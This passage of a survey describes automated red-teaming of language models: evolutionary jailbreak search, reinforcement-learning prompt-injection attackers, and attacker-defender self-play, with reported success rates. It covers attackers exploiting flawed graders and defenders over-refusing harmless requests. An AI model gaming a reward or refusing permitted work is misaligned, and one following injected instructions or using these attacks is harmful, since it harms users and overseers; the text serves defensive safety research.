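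The held-out prompts came from the same search against the same model, so they tested the trained model on attacks much like those in its training data. When the researchers ran a fresh search against the trained model, the success rate reached 39% after 2,000 iterations. That is less than half the original rate but over a hundred times the rate on the held-out archives. The 39% figure is a better estimate of how the trained model would fare against an adaptive attacker. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to make the model more robust. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) writes that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

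### RainbowPlus

Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell, so it discards every successful attack that narrowly loses a comparison. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. A prompt's fitness is the probability that a judge model labels the target's reply unsafe, and the cell keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Scoring M new prompts also takes only M judgements, while comparing them with m occupants takes M × m.

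The table gives success rates for searches that began with prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a public set. The last column shows how many prompts the full version of RainbowPlus collected, averaged over six such sets, whereas Rainbow Teaming always ends with 100 prompts.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell | Prompts collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
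| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 8,100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 7,165 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 79.1% | 91.0% | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.4% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 10,418 |

Dang and colleagues' headline result combines figures from two versions of RainbowPlus. The full version produced 10,418 prompts, while the 95.6% success rate comes from a version that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. The full version's success rate was 87.4%, still a large gain over the original method's 54.4%. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because RainbowPlus generates 20 candidates per iteration and the original method generates one. The search and the final evaluation also used two sizes of the same safety classifier as judges, so the second judge could repeat the first's errors.

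It is unclear whether the larger archive is also more varied. Dang and colleagues report a diversity (1 minus Self-BLEU) of about 0.84 for both methods on most targets. But for RainbowPlus they measured only the version with one prompt per cell, because comparing thousands of prompts with one another takes too much computation. The 10,418 prompts in the larger archive could include many near-copies.

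In a separate test on HarmBench, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% across 12 models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. RainbowPlus was much stronger against Llama 2 7B (79% against 36%) and weaker against GPT-4.1 Nano (6% against 20.5%).

### A near-zero diversity score

Wang and colleagues reached a very different result for Rainbow Teaming when they compared the diversity of the attacks in OpenRT. They used an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a vector e so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An attack's diversity is the average cosine distance over all pairs of its n successful prompts:

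D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)).

D is 0 if all the prompts are identical. Against GPT-5.2, Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001, GPTFuzzer 0.53, PAIR 0.79 and EvoSynth 0.82, the highest of all. EvoSynth uses several agents to evolve attack-generating code rather than prompts. Claudini similarly searches over attack algorithms.

Wang and colleagues concluded from a diversity score near zero that Rainbow Teaming wrote virtually identical prompts for different requests. That would contradict the method's purpose, but the score is weak evidence. Their version succeeded on only 0.5% of requests against GPT-5.2, and all their reported success rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests and therefore a single success. One successful prompt makes no pairs to compare, so the diversity formula gives zero divided by zero, and the near-zero score may only be the software's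 default. However, HADES, an attack that uses images, scored 0.60 for diversity despite having no successes against GPT-5.2, which doesn't fit the definition of the score. If Wang and colleagues included failed prompts in some of the scores, Rainbow Teaming's low score could reflect real repetition.

Any such repetition might come from OpenRT's implementation, which applies the method to HarmBench's specific requests. Samvelyan and colleagues had warned that an undirected search is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour. The implementation also succeeded on 73.5% of requests against Gemini 3 Pro but only 5.5% against Mistral Large 3, although nearly every other attack did at least as well against the Mistral model. Dang and colleagues' version of Rainbow Teaming scored 0.83 to 0.85 for diversity, but they measured overlap in wording, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

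EvoSynth's score of 0.82 also calls for caution, because some of the distance between its successful prompts comes from their subjects alone. It succeeded on 99% of the requests, so those prompts covered many subjects. PAIR scored almost as high with a few strategies in its instructions, while attacks that insert every request into the same fixed text scored as low as 0.06. The metric therefore seems to measure whether an attack writes new text for each request rather than how many strategies it uses. Seven of EvoSynth's eight authors also worked on OpenRT, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

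### People choose the axes

MAP-Elites searches a "user-defined feature space", and in Rainbow Teaming the researchers wrote both lists of ten categories. The search can't add an eleventh attack style. If it produces a prompt in a new style, it files the prompt under one of the existing styles and doesn't mark it as new. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both name the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest finding categories automatically. Researchers can also add more by hand, but the search then has many more cells to fill, since a third axis with ten values would turn 100 cells into 1,000.

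A cell's label also records only what the mutator was told to write. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the mutator rewrites the prompt and does not use a classifier to place the result, partly because classifiers make mistakes. A prompt in the role-play column may work for some reason other than role play, so a full grid may contain far fewer than 100 distinct attacks.

The problem also arises outside prompt search. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argued in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions in different cells are likely to share much of their underlying make-up, even when they behave very differently. This similarity helps the search, because a good solution for one cell needs only small changes to work in another. But it also makes a well-filled grid poor evidence that the solutions work in different ways.

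Evolutionary search can also preserve variety without a grid. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) scores attacks on success and perplexity and keeps a Pareto front, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. This removes the need to list categories, but people still choose the two measures. Two attacks with the same scores may also work in different ways.

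## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP start a new search for each goal, and evolutionary search produces a fixed set of prompts. Reinforcement learning does most of the searching while training the attacker's weights, so the trained attacker can write an attack for a new goal in a single pass. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way in 2022. Most recent attackers use a newer algorithm, GRPO, which works against weak targets, but in its plain form the attacker learns almost nothing from well-defended ones.

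### The objective

Training against a fixed target looks for the attacker π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a goal, y is an attack that π writes for it, and r is the reward, usually the judge's score. E is the average over goals and attacks. π₀ is the starting model, and the KL term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the attacks that π writes. If training has made an attack 100 times as probable, that logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.1, this subtracts 0.46 from the attack's reward, almost half the total if a success earns 1.

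The penalty slowed the attacker's narrowing in the 2022 experiment, but it also limits how far an attacker can specialise. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer and found that even a penalty weight (β) of 0.01 clearly lowered its reward. They set β to zero, since an attacker doesn't need to keep its general abilities. Its attacks stayed readable, probably because it started as a fluent language model. But some grew extremely long and repetitive, so they rewarded successful attacks only if they also followed a set format.

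### Comparing attacks within a group

A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard goal and poor on an easy one, so training needs an estimate of what to expect. Older algorithms train a second model to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several attacks on the same goal and compares each with the group's average. The advantage of attack i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

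Suppose the attacker makes 16 attempts to get a complete essay from the homework assistant, and four succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the four successful attacks more probable and those in the other 12 less probable, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also limits how much one batch of attacks can change any token's probability, so that a lucky attempt doesn't undo the attacker's earlier training.

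If only one of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. If none succeeds, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations treat this as an advantage of zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This happens often with strong targets. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, and if one in a thousand succeeds, 98% do not.

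Wen and colleagues found that an attacker trained with plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, but its success rate stayed near zero against models with defences against prompt injection, even after long training.

### Getting a signal from failures

RL-Hammer adds a second, easier target and sends each attack to both models. The reward is 1 if the attack succeeds against both, α if only against the robust one, 1 − α if only against the easy one, and 0 otherwise. A group in which every attack fails against the robust model can still contain successes against the easy one, so the advantages need not all be zero. The method relies on some strategies that work on the easy model also working on the robust one. Training on the easy model first and switching later didn't work, because the attacker had already specialised in the easy model's weaknesses.

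Wen and colleagues used InjecAgent to test attackers trained by reinforcement learning. In InjecAgent's tasks, the output of an agent's tool contains a planted instruction. Code checked whether the agent took the action the instruction called for, with the correct details. An attacker that trained only against Llama 3.1 8B never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one that trained against both succeeded 98% of the time. The best attacker against GPT-5 reached 72%. The attacker that trained against GPT-4o transferred unevenly to other models, succeeding 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1% against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

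InjecAgent gives the agent only two tools, its own and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark with many tools, RL-Hammer had a success rate of 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are closer to the maximum than they look, because the agents carried out only 63% and 40% of the same instructions when Wen and colleagues gave them as ordinary user requests.

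AutoInject, the system described in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), keeps the best attack so far and queries GPT-4o-mini about whether each new one is more likely to succeed. The probability that GPT-4o-mini assigns to "yes" becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can receive different rewards, and a group of failures can still produce an update. The reward also includes a term for actual success and, optionally, one for whether the agent still completed the user's own task.

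Chen and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing the comparisons, the GRPO updates, or both, and then attacking two agents on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Version of AutoInject | Success against GPT-4.1 Nano | Success against GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without GRPO updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

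The comparisons made little difference against the easier target, where successes were common enough to learn from. Against GPT-5 Nano, they added 11.6 percentage points when the attacker was also training but only two when its weights were frozen, so they helped mainly as a training signal. GPT-4o-mini judges what looks persuasive without seeing how the target would respond, so its errors about the target may misdirect early training. AutoInject adjusts the weight of the comparisons during training so that they don't outweigh real successes.

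In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with evolutionary search on an equal budget, which is rarely done. The two methods performed almost equally on two small open-weight models, at 42.5% and 40% against Qwen3 4B and 35% each against Gemma 3 4B. Against GPT-5 Nano, AutoInject reached 36.6% and evolutionary search 13.9%. Some of that gap may come from the implementation, because Nasr and colleagues had not released their evolutionary method and Chen and colleagues had to write their own version.

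Training can fail even when some attacks succeed. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) observed that an attacker trained with plain GRPO converged on the wording of the first few attacks that worked, and its output became too uniform to find better ones. When the attacker's predictability passes a threshold, they add a bonus for less predictable output, which is larger while successes are rare. They also multiply the advantage of rare successes by up to about five.

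PISmith, plain GRPO and RL-Hammer each started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 100 examples. The target was Meta-SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama with extra training to ignore injected instructions. Averaged over 13 test sets, single attempts succeeded 5% of the time for plain GRPO, 48% for RL-Hammer and 87% for PISmith. PISmith's success rate fell to 9% without the bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes. On InjecAgent, which has tasks similar to the training examples, RL-Hammer reached 98% and PISmith 99%. PISmith's largest leads came on kinds of task absent from the 100 examples.

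These results all show how much an attack's failure depends on how the attacker was trained. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer, after 20 passes through its training data, succeeded against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B but failed against a defended version. Wen and colleagues had used 40 passes, and a single failure after half as much training is weak evidence that the defence would hold against a stronger attacker.

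### AdvGRPO

Jailbreaks allow graded rewards, because a reply can be partly harmful or partly complete. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, built a method at Microsoft called AdvGRPO around several such rewards. GPT-4.1 gives each reply three scores from 0 to 10, for relevance to the goal (a), harm (c) and detail (d). The attack reward is

a · (c + d) / 200.

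An irrelevant reply scores 0, however harmful or detailed it is, while a relevant, fully detailed but harmless reply scores 10 × (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5. This partial credit makes the reward signal less sparse, but it also gives an unsuccessful attack half the maximum reward.

A second reward scores the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the goal, use of the assigned strategy and coherence. It can distinguish between attacks that the target refused, but a prompt can score well without working. Attackers that reason before writing receive a third reward for concise reasoning that stays committed to the task, because the reasoning of safety-trained models often led them not to attack.

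AdvGRPO computes a separate group advantage for each reward before combining them. Suppose the attack reward varies between 0 and 0.1 within a group while the prompt reward varies between 0.2 and 0.9. Adding the raw rewards would make the prompt reward determine almost the whole ranking. Normalising each reward first gives them the same spread, and the weights (1 for the attack reward and 0.5 for each of the others) then set their relative influence.

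The attacker trained first on single messages and then on conversations of up to three turns, in which it could read the target's replies. Each turn received its own reward, so a good opening could earn credit even if the conversation later failed. During training, GPT-4.1 was both the target and the model that scored the rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged the final results with the HarmBench classifier instead, which makes it less likely that the attacker's measured success came only from learning what GPT-4.1 scored highly.

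The table gives success rates against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns. "Refusals removed" means that further changes stopped the model from refusing harmful requests but did not teach it to attack.

| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, as released | 59.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, refusals removed | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvGRPO | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 27.5% | 37.0% |
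| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGRPO | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, refusals removed | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 11.6% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5 14B is the most useful comparison because it appears in all three conditions. Removing its refusals didn't help and may have hurt slightly, while training it to attack added about 31 percentage points. Being willing to discuss harmful subjects is evidently different from being good at getting another model to discuss them. The low scores for the other models are harder to interpret because the table has no results for their released versions. Instructions also mattered. GPT-4o without refusals reached 45.8% on AdvBench when it followed the Crescendo procedure. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their conclusion to the relatively small models they tested, and a much more capable model might attack well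 without special training.

They also say that a good attacker must have its refusals removed, but their results suggest that this needn't be a separate step. The AdvGRPO attackers all began as ordinary safety-trained models. One of them, the reasoning model Qwen3.5 9B, succeeded on none of the AdvBench goals before training and on 79.1% afterwards, using single messages. It stopped censoring its own reasoning after about ten training steps.

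The 14B multi-turn attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against Phi-4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, none of which it was trained against. All three are small models, so the result shows that the attacker transfers to unfamiliar targets, but not that it transfers to stronger ones. The attacks became less varied during training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained a defender alongside the attacker.

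A comparison with SEMA, an earlier attacker that writes all its turns before seeing any reply, suggests that reading the target's replies helps on unfamiliar goals. Both methods were trained on AdvBench goals. Against GPT-4.1, SEMA did slightly better on other AdvBench goals (92.5% to 90%), but AdvGRPO did better on HarmBench (91% to 84.5%). AdvGRPO also did better on HarmBench against all three unfamiliar targets.

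An attacker trained against a fixed target may learn that target's quirks. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues found that such attackers did well mainly against the target they had trained on. Against other targets, they did worse than attackers trained against targets that were also learning.

### Goals outside the training set

Most of these attackers were trained on a single kind of failure, such as harmful replies or injected actions. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) asked whether an attacker could learn to pursue any goal that a user describes in a sentence, such as "cause the target to insult someone". A large language model turns the description into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker, Qwen3 8B,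 receives the goal with one example and one disguise and writes an attack. Its reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output from which the system can't extract an attack.

The attacker trained on 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive language, with 36,220 combinations of goal, example and disguise. The researchers held back six other goals from training, all related to code. Three of these were to make the target write programs that import nonexistent software packages, which is dangerous because a criminal could publish malware under the invented name.

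The attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals with new combinations, compared with 33.9% for the original Qwen3 8B with the same detailed instructions. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the original model. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, but the validation results would not have led anyone to choose it, so 29.4% is the fairer estimate of what a user could expect on new goals.

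Training therefore helped on new goals, but far less than on familiar ones. The gap between 85% and 29.4% also partly reflects a change of judge. For the training goals, a language model judged success using the generated questions. For the held-out goals, success was judged by detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, which mostly search for fixed text patterns. On some held-out goals, neither the original nor the trained attacker succeeded, because the generated instructions had drifted from what the detector checked for. Some held-out success rates peaked before the end of training, a sign that the attacker was beginning to overfit to its 15 training goals.

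Training on a wider range of tasks may make an attacker more effective. Yin and colleagues first trained PISmith on office tasks from AgentDojo, and its single attempts against GPT-5 Nano succeeded 24% of the time across the whole benchmark. Adding training tasks from a second benchmark raised the success rate to 52%.

### Exploiting the grader

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to increase its reward, even when the target hasn't failed in any way that matters. Before using many goals, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with garak's detectors as judges. One goal was to make the target write malware, but the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, since whether a program is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and the detector counted the harmless code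 the target wrote as a success.

They found no significant cases of this kind when the attacker trained on many goals with generated questions, perhaps because no single trick satisfied every set of questions. Wen and colleagues saw a simpler version of the problem when they gave RL-Hammer a small separate reward for correct formatting. The attacker learned to format its output correctly but neglected the attack.

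A grader can also be wrong because the rule it enforces is ambiguous. In an appendix to *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues describe a target that was told not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program that checked whether it complied. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Most people would read the rule as a ban on decorative symbols, but the program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the target could lose even if it answered sensibly. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such edge cases.

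In a less clear-cut example, the target had to report the first car brand in the attacker's message. The attacker named one brand in a section labelled as outside the message and a second in a section labelled as the message, and the target reported the second. The grader counted this as a failure because the attacker had sent both sections. The target had let an untrusted sender redefine the rule, which is a real weakness, but "the attacker's message" could also be read as meaning only the section labelled as the message.

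OpenAI's main protection is to give no reward to attacks that break the threat model. For prompt injections, the system usually places the attack in a fixed position, such as one email or search result, so the attacker can't alter the user's request or how a tool works. Programs and language models then check requirements such as length and format. For jailbreaks, one filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change such as translation, because the target's reply would give the user nothing new. Another rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation. AdvGRPO has a similar check for an attacker that answers the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the target.

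These checks examine the attack, so they can't catch every error in the grading. A request for a reply in Chinese, for example, is an ordinary message. Keeping the attacker from being rewarded for it would take a clearer rule or a better grader, and someone would first have to notice the problem by reading the successful attacks.

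## Training attacker and defender together

Nearly all the attackers described so far worked against a fixed target. Once such an attacker finds an attack that succeeds almost every time, it gains little by looking for another. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks has a similar problem, because it can learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others.

An attacker training with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and the same is true if they all succeed. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is

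pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

When training compares rewards within a group of attempts, a group in which every attack succeeds or every attack fails provides no learning signal. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of this in a group of 16 is about 0.00003 when p is 0.5, but 0.85 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. An attacker that nearly always wins therefore learns as little as one that nearly always loses, and the same holds for the defender. Self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other, can keep p away from both extremes, because training the side that is behind makes the other side's task harder.

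In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, with training an attacker against a fixed defender and training a defender on fixed attacks. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% under self-play. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted almost all of them, but 50.5% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a public test set, still worked on it, compared with 37.2% after self-play.

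### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker receives one of 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and rewrites it. It should hide the purpose of a harmful prompt and make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. With the homework assistant, the attacker could win by getting it to write a complete essay or to refuse a legitimate question about one.

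A judge model labels whether the prompt was harmful and whether the reply was harmful or a refusal, labeling each separately. The defender's reward depends on these labels, and the attacker receives the negative of that reward. Both also receive a reward for correct formatting, and the attacker receives another for keeping the seed's intent.

Without those extra terms, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss:

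min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(a, d)].

Here a is the attack, d is the reply, and r is the judge's score from −1 to 1. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt if a refusal scores zero. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If the reply to any prompt scored below zero, the attacker could send only that prompt and make the average negative, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

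"Safe" in this proof means safe according to the judge, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. For Qwen2.5 14B, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 37.2%, a large improvement but far from the guarantee. In the version with hidden reasoning, training on the game alone also reduced the model's win rate on a test of ordinary instruction-following from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary conversations restored the win rate to 38.1%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was then 37.2% instead of 27.2%.

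### Two models and a judge that compares

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against sharing weights between attacker and defender, because updates for one role can interfere with the other, and because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

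AdvGame also does not use a zero-sum reward. With a zero-sum reward, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, because the defender has then neither helped nor refused properly, even though the attacker hasn't found a useful weakness. In AdvGame, the attacker must get the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so making it produce gibberish does not count as a win.

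For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two replies to each. The judge chooses the better reply to each prompt, and these choices train the defender. The judge then compares the better replies to the two prompts to decide which prompt was the stronger attack. Training on such choices uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β · log[π(w)π₀(l) / (π₀(w)π(l))]).

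Here w is the winning text, l is the losing text, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training, the fraction is 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the fraction becomes 4 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. The method doesn't need a numerical score for any single reply. AdvGame generates the prompts and replies with a running average of each model's recent weights to smooth out sudden changes.

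The table gives attack success rates against Qwen2.5 7B. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of jailbreaks that users shared online.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
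| AdvGame with DPO, replies scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO, no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Keeping the attacker fixed almost doubled the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench. Scoring replies separately or dropping the running average did much more damage. An improving attacker helped, but in this experiment it mattered less than a reliable judge and stable training.

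The defender also resisted adaptive attacks reasonably well. PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 45% to 7.2%, and TAP's from 48.8% to 10%. GCG, which produces unreadable text unlike anything in AdvGame's training, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

### Alternating GRPO

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for joint training. Bullwinkel and colleagues got it to work with AdvGRPO, which makes three changes. First, the attacker starts with the single-message training described earlier, while the defender starts as the released version of Qwen2.5 7B. Second, the two models then alternate, each training for ten steps while the other is frozen. Third, AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately.

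On harmful goals, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attack reward. On harmless requests, its reward is a score for how relevant and detailed its answer is. A separate check gives the defender zero if it answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because this would otherwise be an easy way to confuse the judge.

The first four columns of results are attack success rates. The last is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in XSTest that the defender answered.

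| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

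AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on XSTest is misleading. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the AdvGame and Self-RedTeam results from Paulus and colleagues. In that earlier evaluation, the original model answered only 82.4% of the same requests, and AdvGame lowered that rate by 1.2 percentage points. The success rates have the same problem, since the two groups report different figures for the original model on HarmBench, 18.8% and 31.6%.

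The differences within AdvGRPO are easier to interpret. The larger attacker produced a more robust defender on all four tests, but about a quarter of the DAN prompts and a fifth of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked against this defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker had come to use only a few ways of framing a request, so the defender had little practice with other styles. They propose adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training.

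### Refusing everything, winning too early and forgetting

A defender that refuses every request never gives a harmful reply, but it is useless. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that refusing everything is an equilibrium when the game contains only malicious users and refusals are always safe, because the defender already has the highest possible score and no attacker can lower it.

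In practice, the trained defender usually refuses more harmless requests than before, but not all of them. La Malfa and colleagues trained attackers and defenders as separate small sets of added weights on one frozen model. For Gemma 4 26B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. For Qwen3.6 35B, the attack success rate fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. AdvGame had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before training and 69.9% afterwards. Including harmless prompts in the game, as AdvGame does, discourages blanket refusal but doesn't prevent all unnecessary refusals.

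*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discourages refusal by giving the defender −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and 1 for a safe and helpful reply. It also trains the judge, using majority votes from several other models as labels, so that the judge can keep up with the attacker and defender. After ten rounds, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in the defender's reasoning scores. But the reward favours some risky answers over refusal. A reply with a 40% chance of being unsafe and a 60% chance of being safe and helpful has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

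The defender can also win too early. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start without special training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without the attacker's head start, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak after joint training was 32.1% instead of 21.8%. Each average covers only three runs, and the results without the head start varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

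An attacker that falls behind the defender may get worse with more training. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the attacker from MAGIC, an earlier joint-training method, on four models it hadn't trained against. It succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 steps but only 14.3% after 300, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. DACE's own attacker, which also earned a reward for using neglected strategies, reached 67.7% after 300 steps.

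Forgetting occurs when the defender adapts to new attacks and loses its resistance to old ones. Yu and colleagues measure it by taking the attacks that worked at an earlier step t₀ and averaging the change in their success rate by a later step t:

F(t₀, t) = E[ASRₜ(x) − ASRₜ₀(x)].

This definition can miss the problem. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 70% at step 300. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but F(100, 300) is −0.1, which counts as an improvement.

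DACE counters forgetting by storing successful attacks and mixing them into later training. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of working is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). A new attack enters with one success, for an estimate of 2/3. If the defender then resists it three times in the same round, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the system removes it, but one lucky refusal isn't enough. The counts shrink by a tenth each round so that old evidence matters less. To choose an attack to replay, the system draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates and picks the attack with the highest value. This gives uncertain attacks another chance to be tested.

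Yu and colleagues also tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, which measures forgetting more directly than F does. None of those attackers succeeded more than 1.88% of the time. But replay can't prepare a defender for attacks that its attacker never generates. DACE trains on single messages, and a multi-turn attack still succeeded on 79.1% of goals against the DACE defender, down from 94.9% before training.

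### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, is the largest documented use of self-play for safety training. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, then their best model, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5-series production model. GPT-Red trained against a population of defenders that were themselves training, which also discouraged it from settling on one attack. Each round works as follows:

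1. The system chooses a task, consisting of a conversation and a set of files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, usually in the result of one of the defender's tool calls, and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at that position.
3. The attacker drafts attacks in its own files and tries them on the defender through a tool. It submits one final attack, and the system discards the trial runs.
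4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The system inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system works out the rewards from whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Most of the tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training, where agents search the web, read email and calendars, call software functions or write code. To turn a task into an attack environment, the system interrupts a tool call and lets the attacker edit part of what the defender is about to read, such as the body of an email or a section of a web page. Some environments accept only images, which GPT-Red makes with an image generator. Because it reuses training tasks, OpenAI doesn't have to invent thousands of scenarios, and it gets more attack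 environments as it trains its agents on new kinds of work.

Suppose a user asks an agent, the defender, for a library's opening hours. The attacker can edit one search result and tries to make the agent add a poem about ducks. If the agent gives the hours without the poem, it has done what it should. If the poem appears, the attack has succeeded, even if the hours are correct. If the agent stops work because the page looks suspicious, the attack and the user's task have both failed. The two sides' rewards are therefore usually not exact opposites, and a defender that refuses everything does badly.

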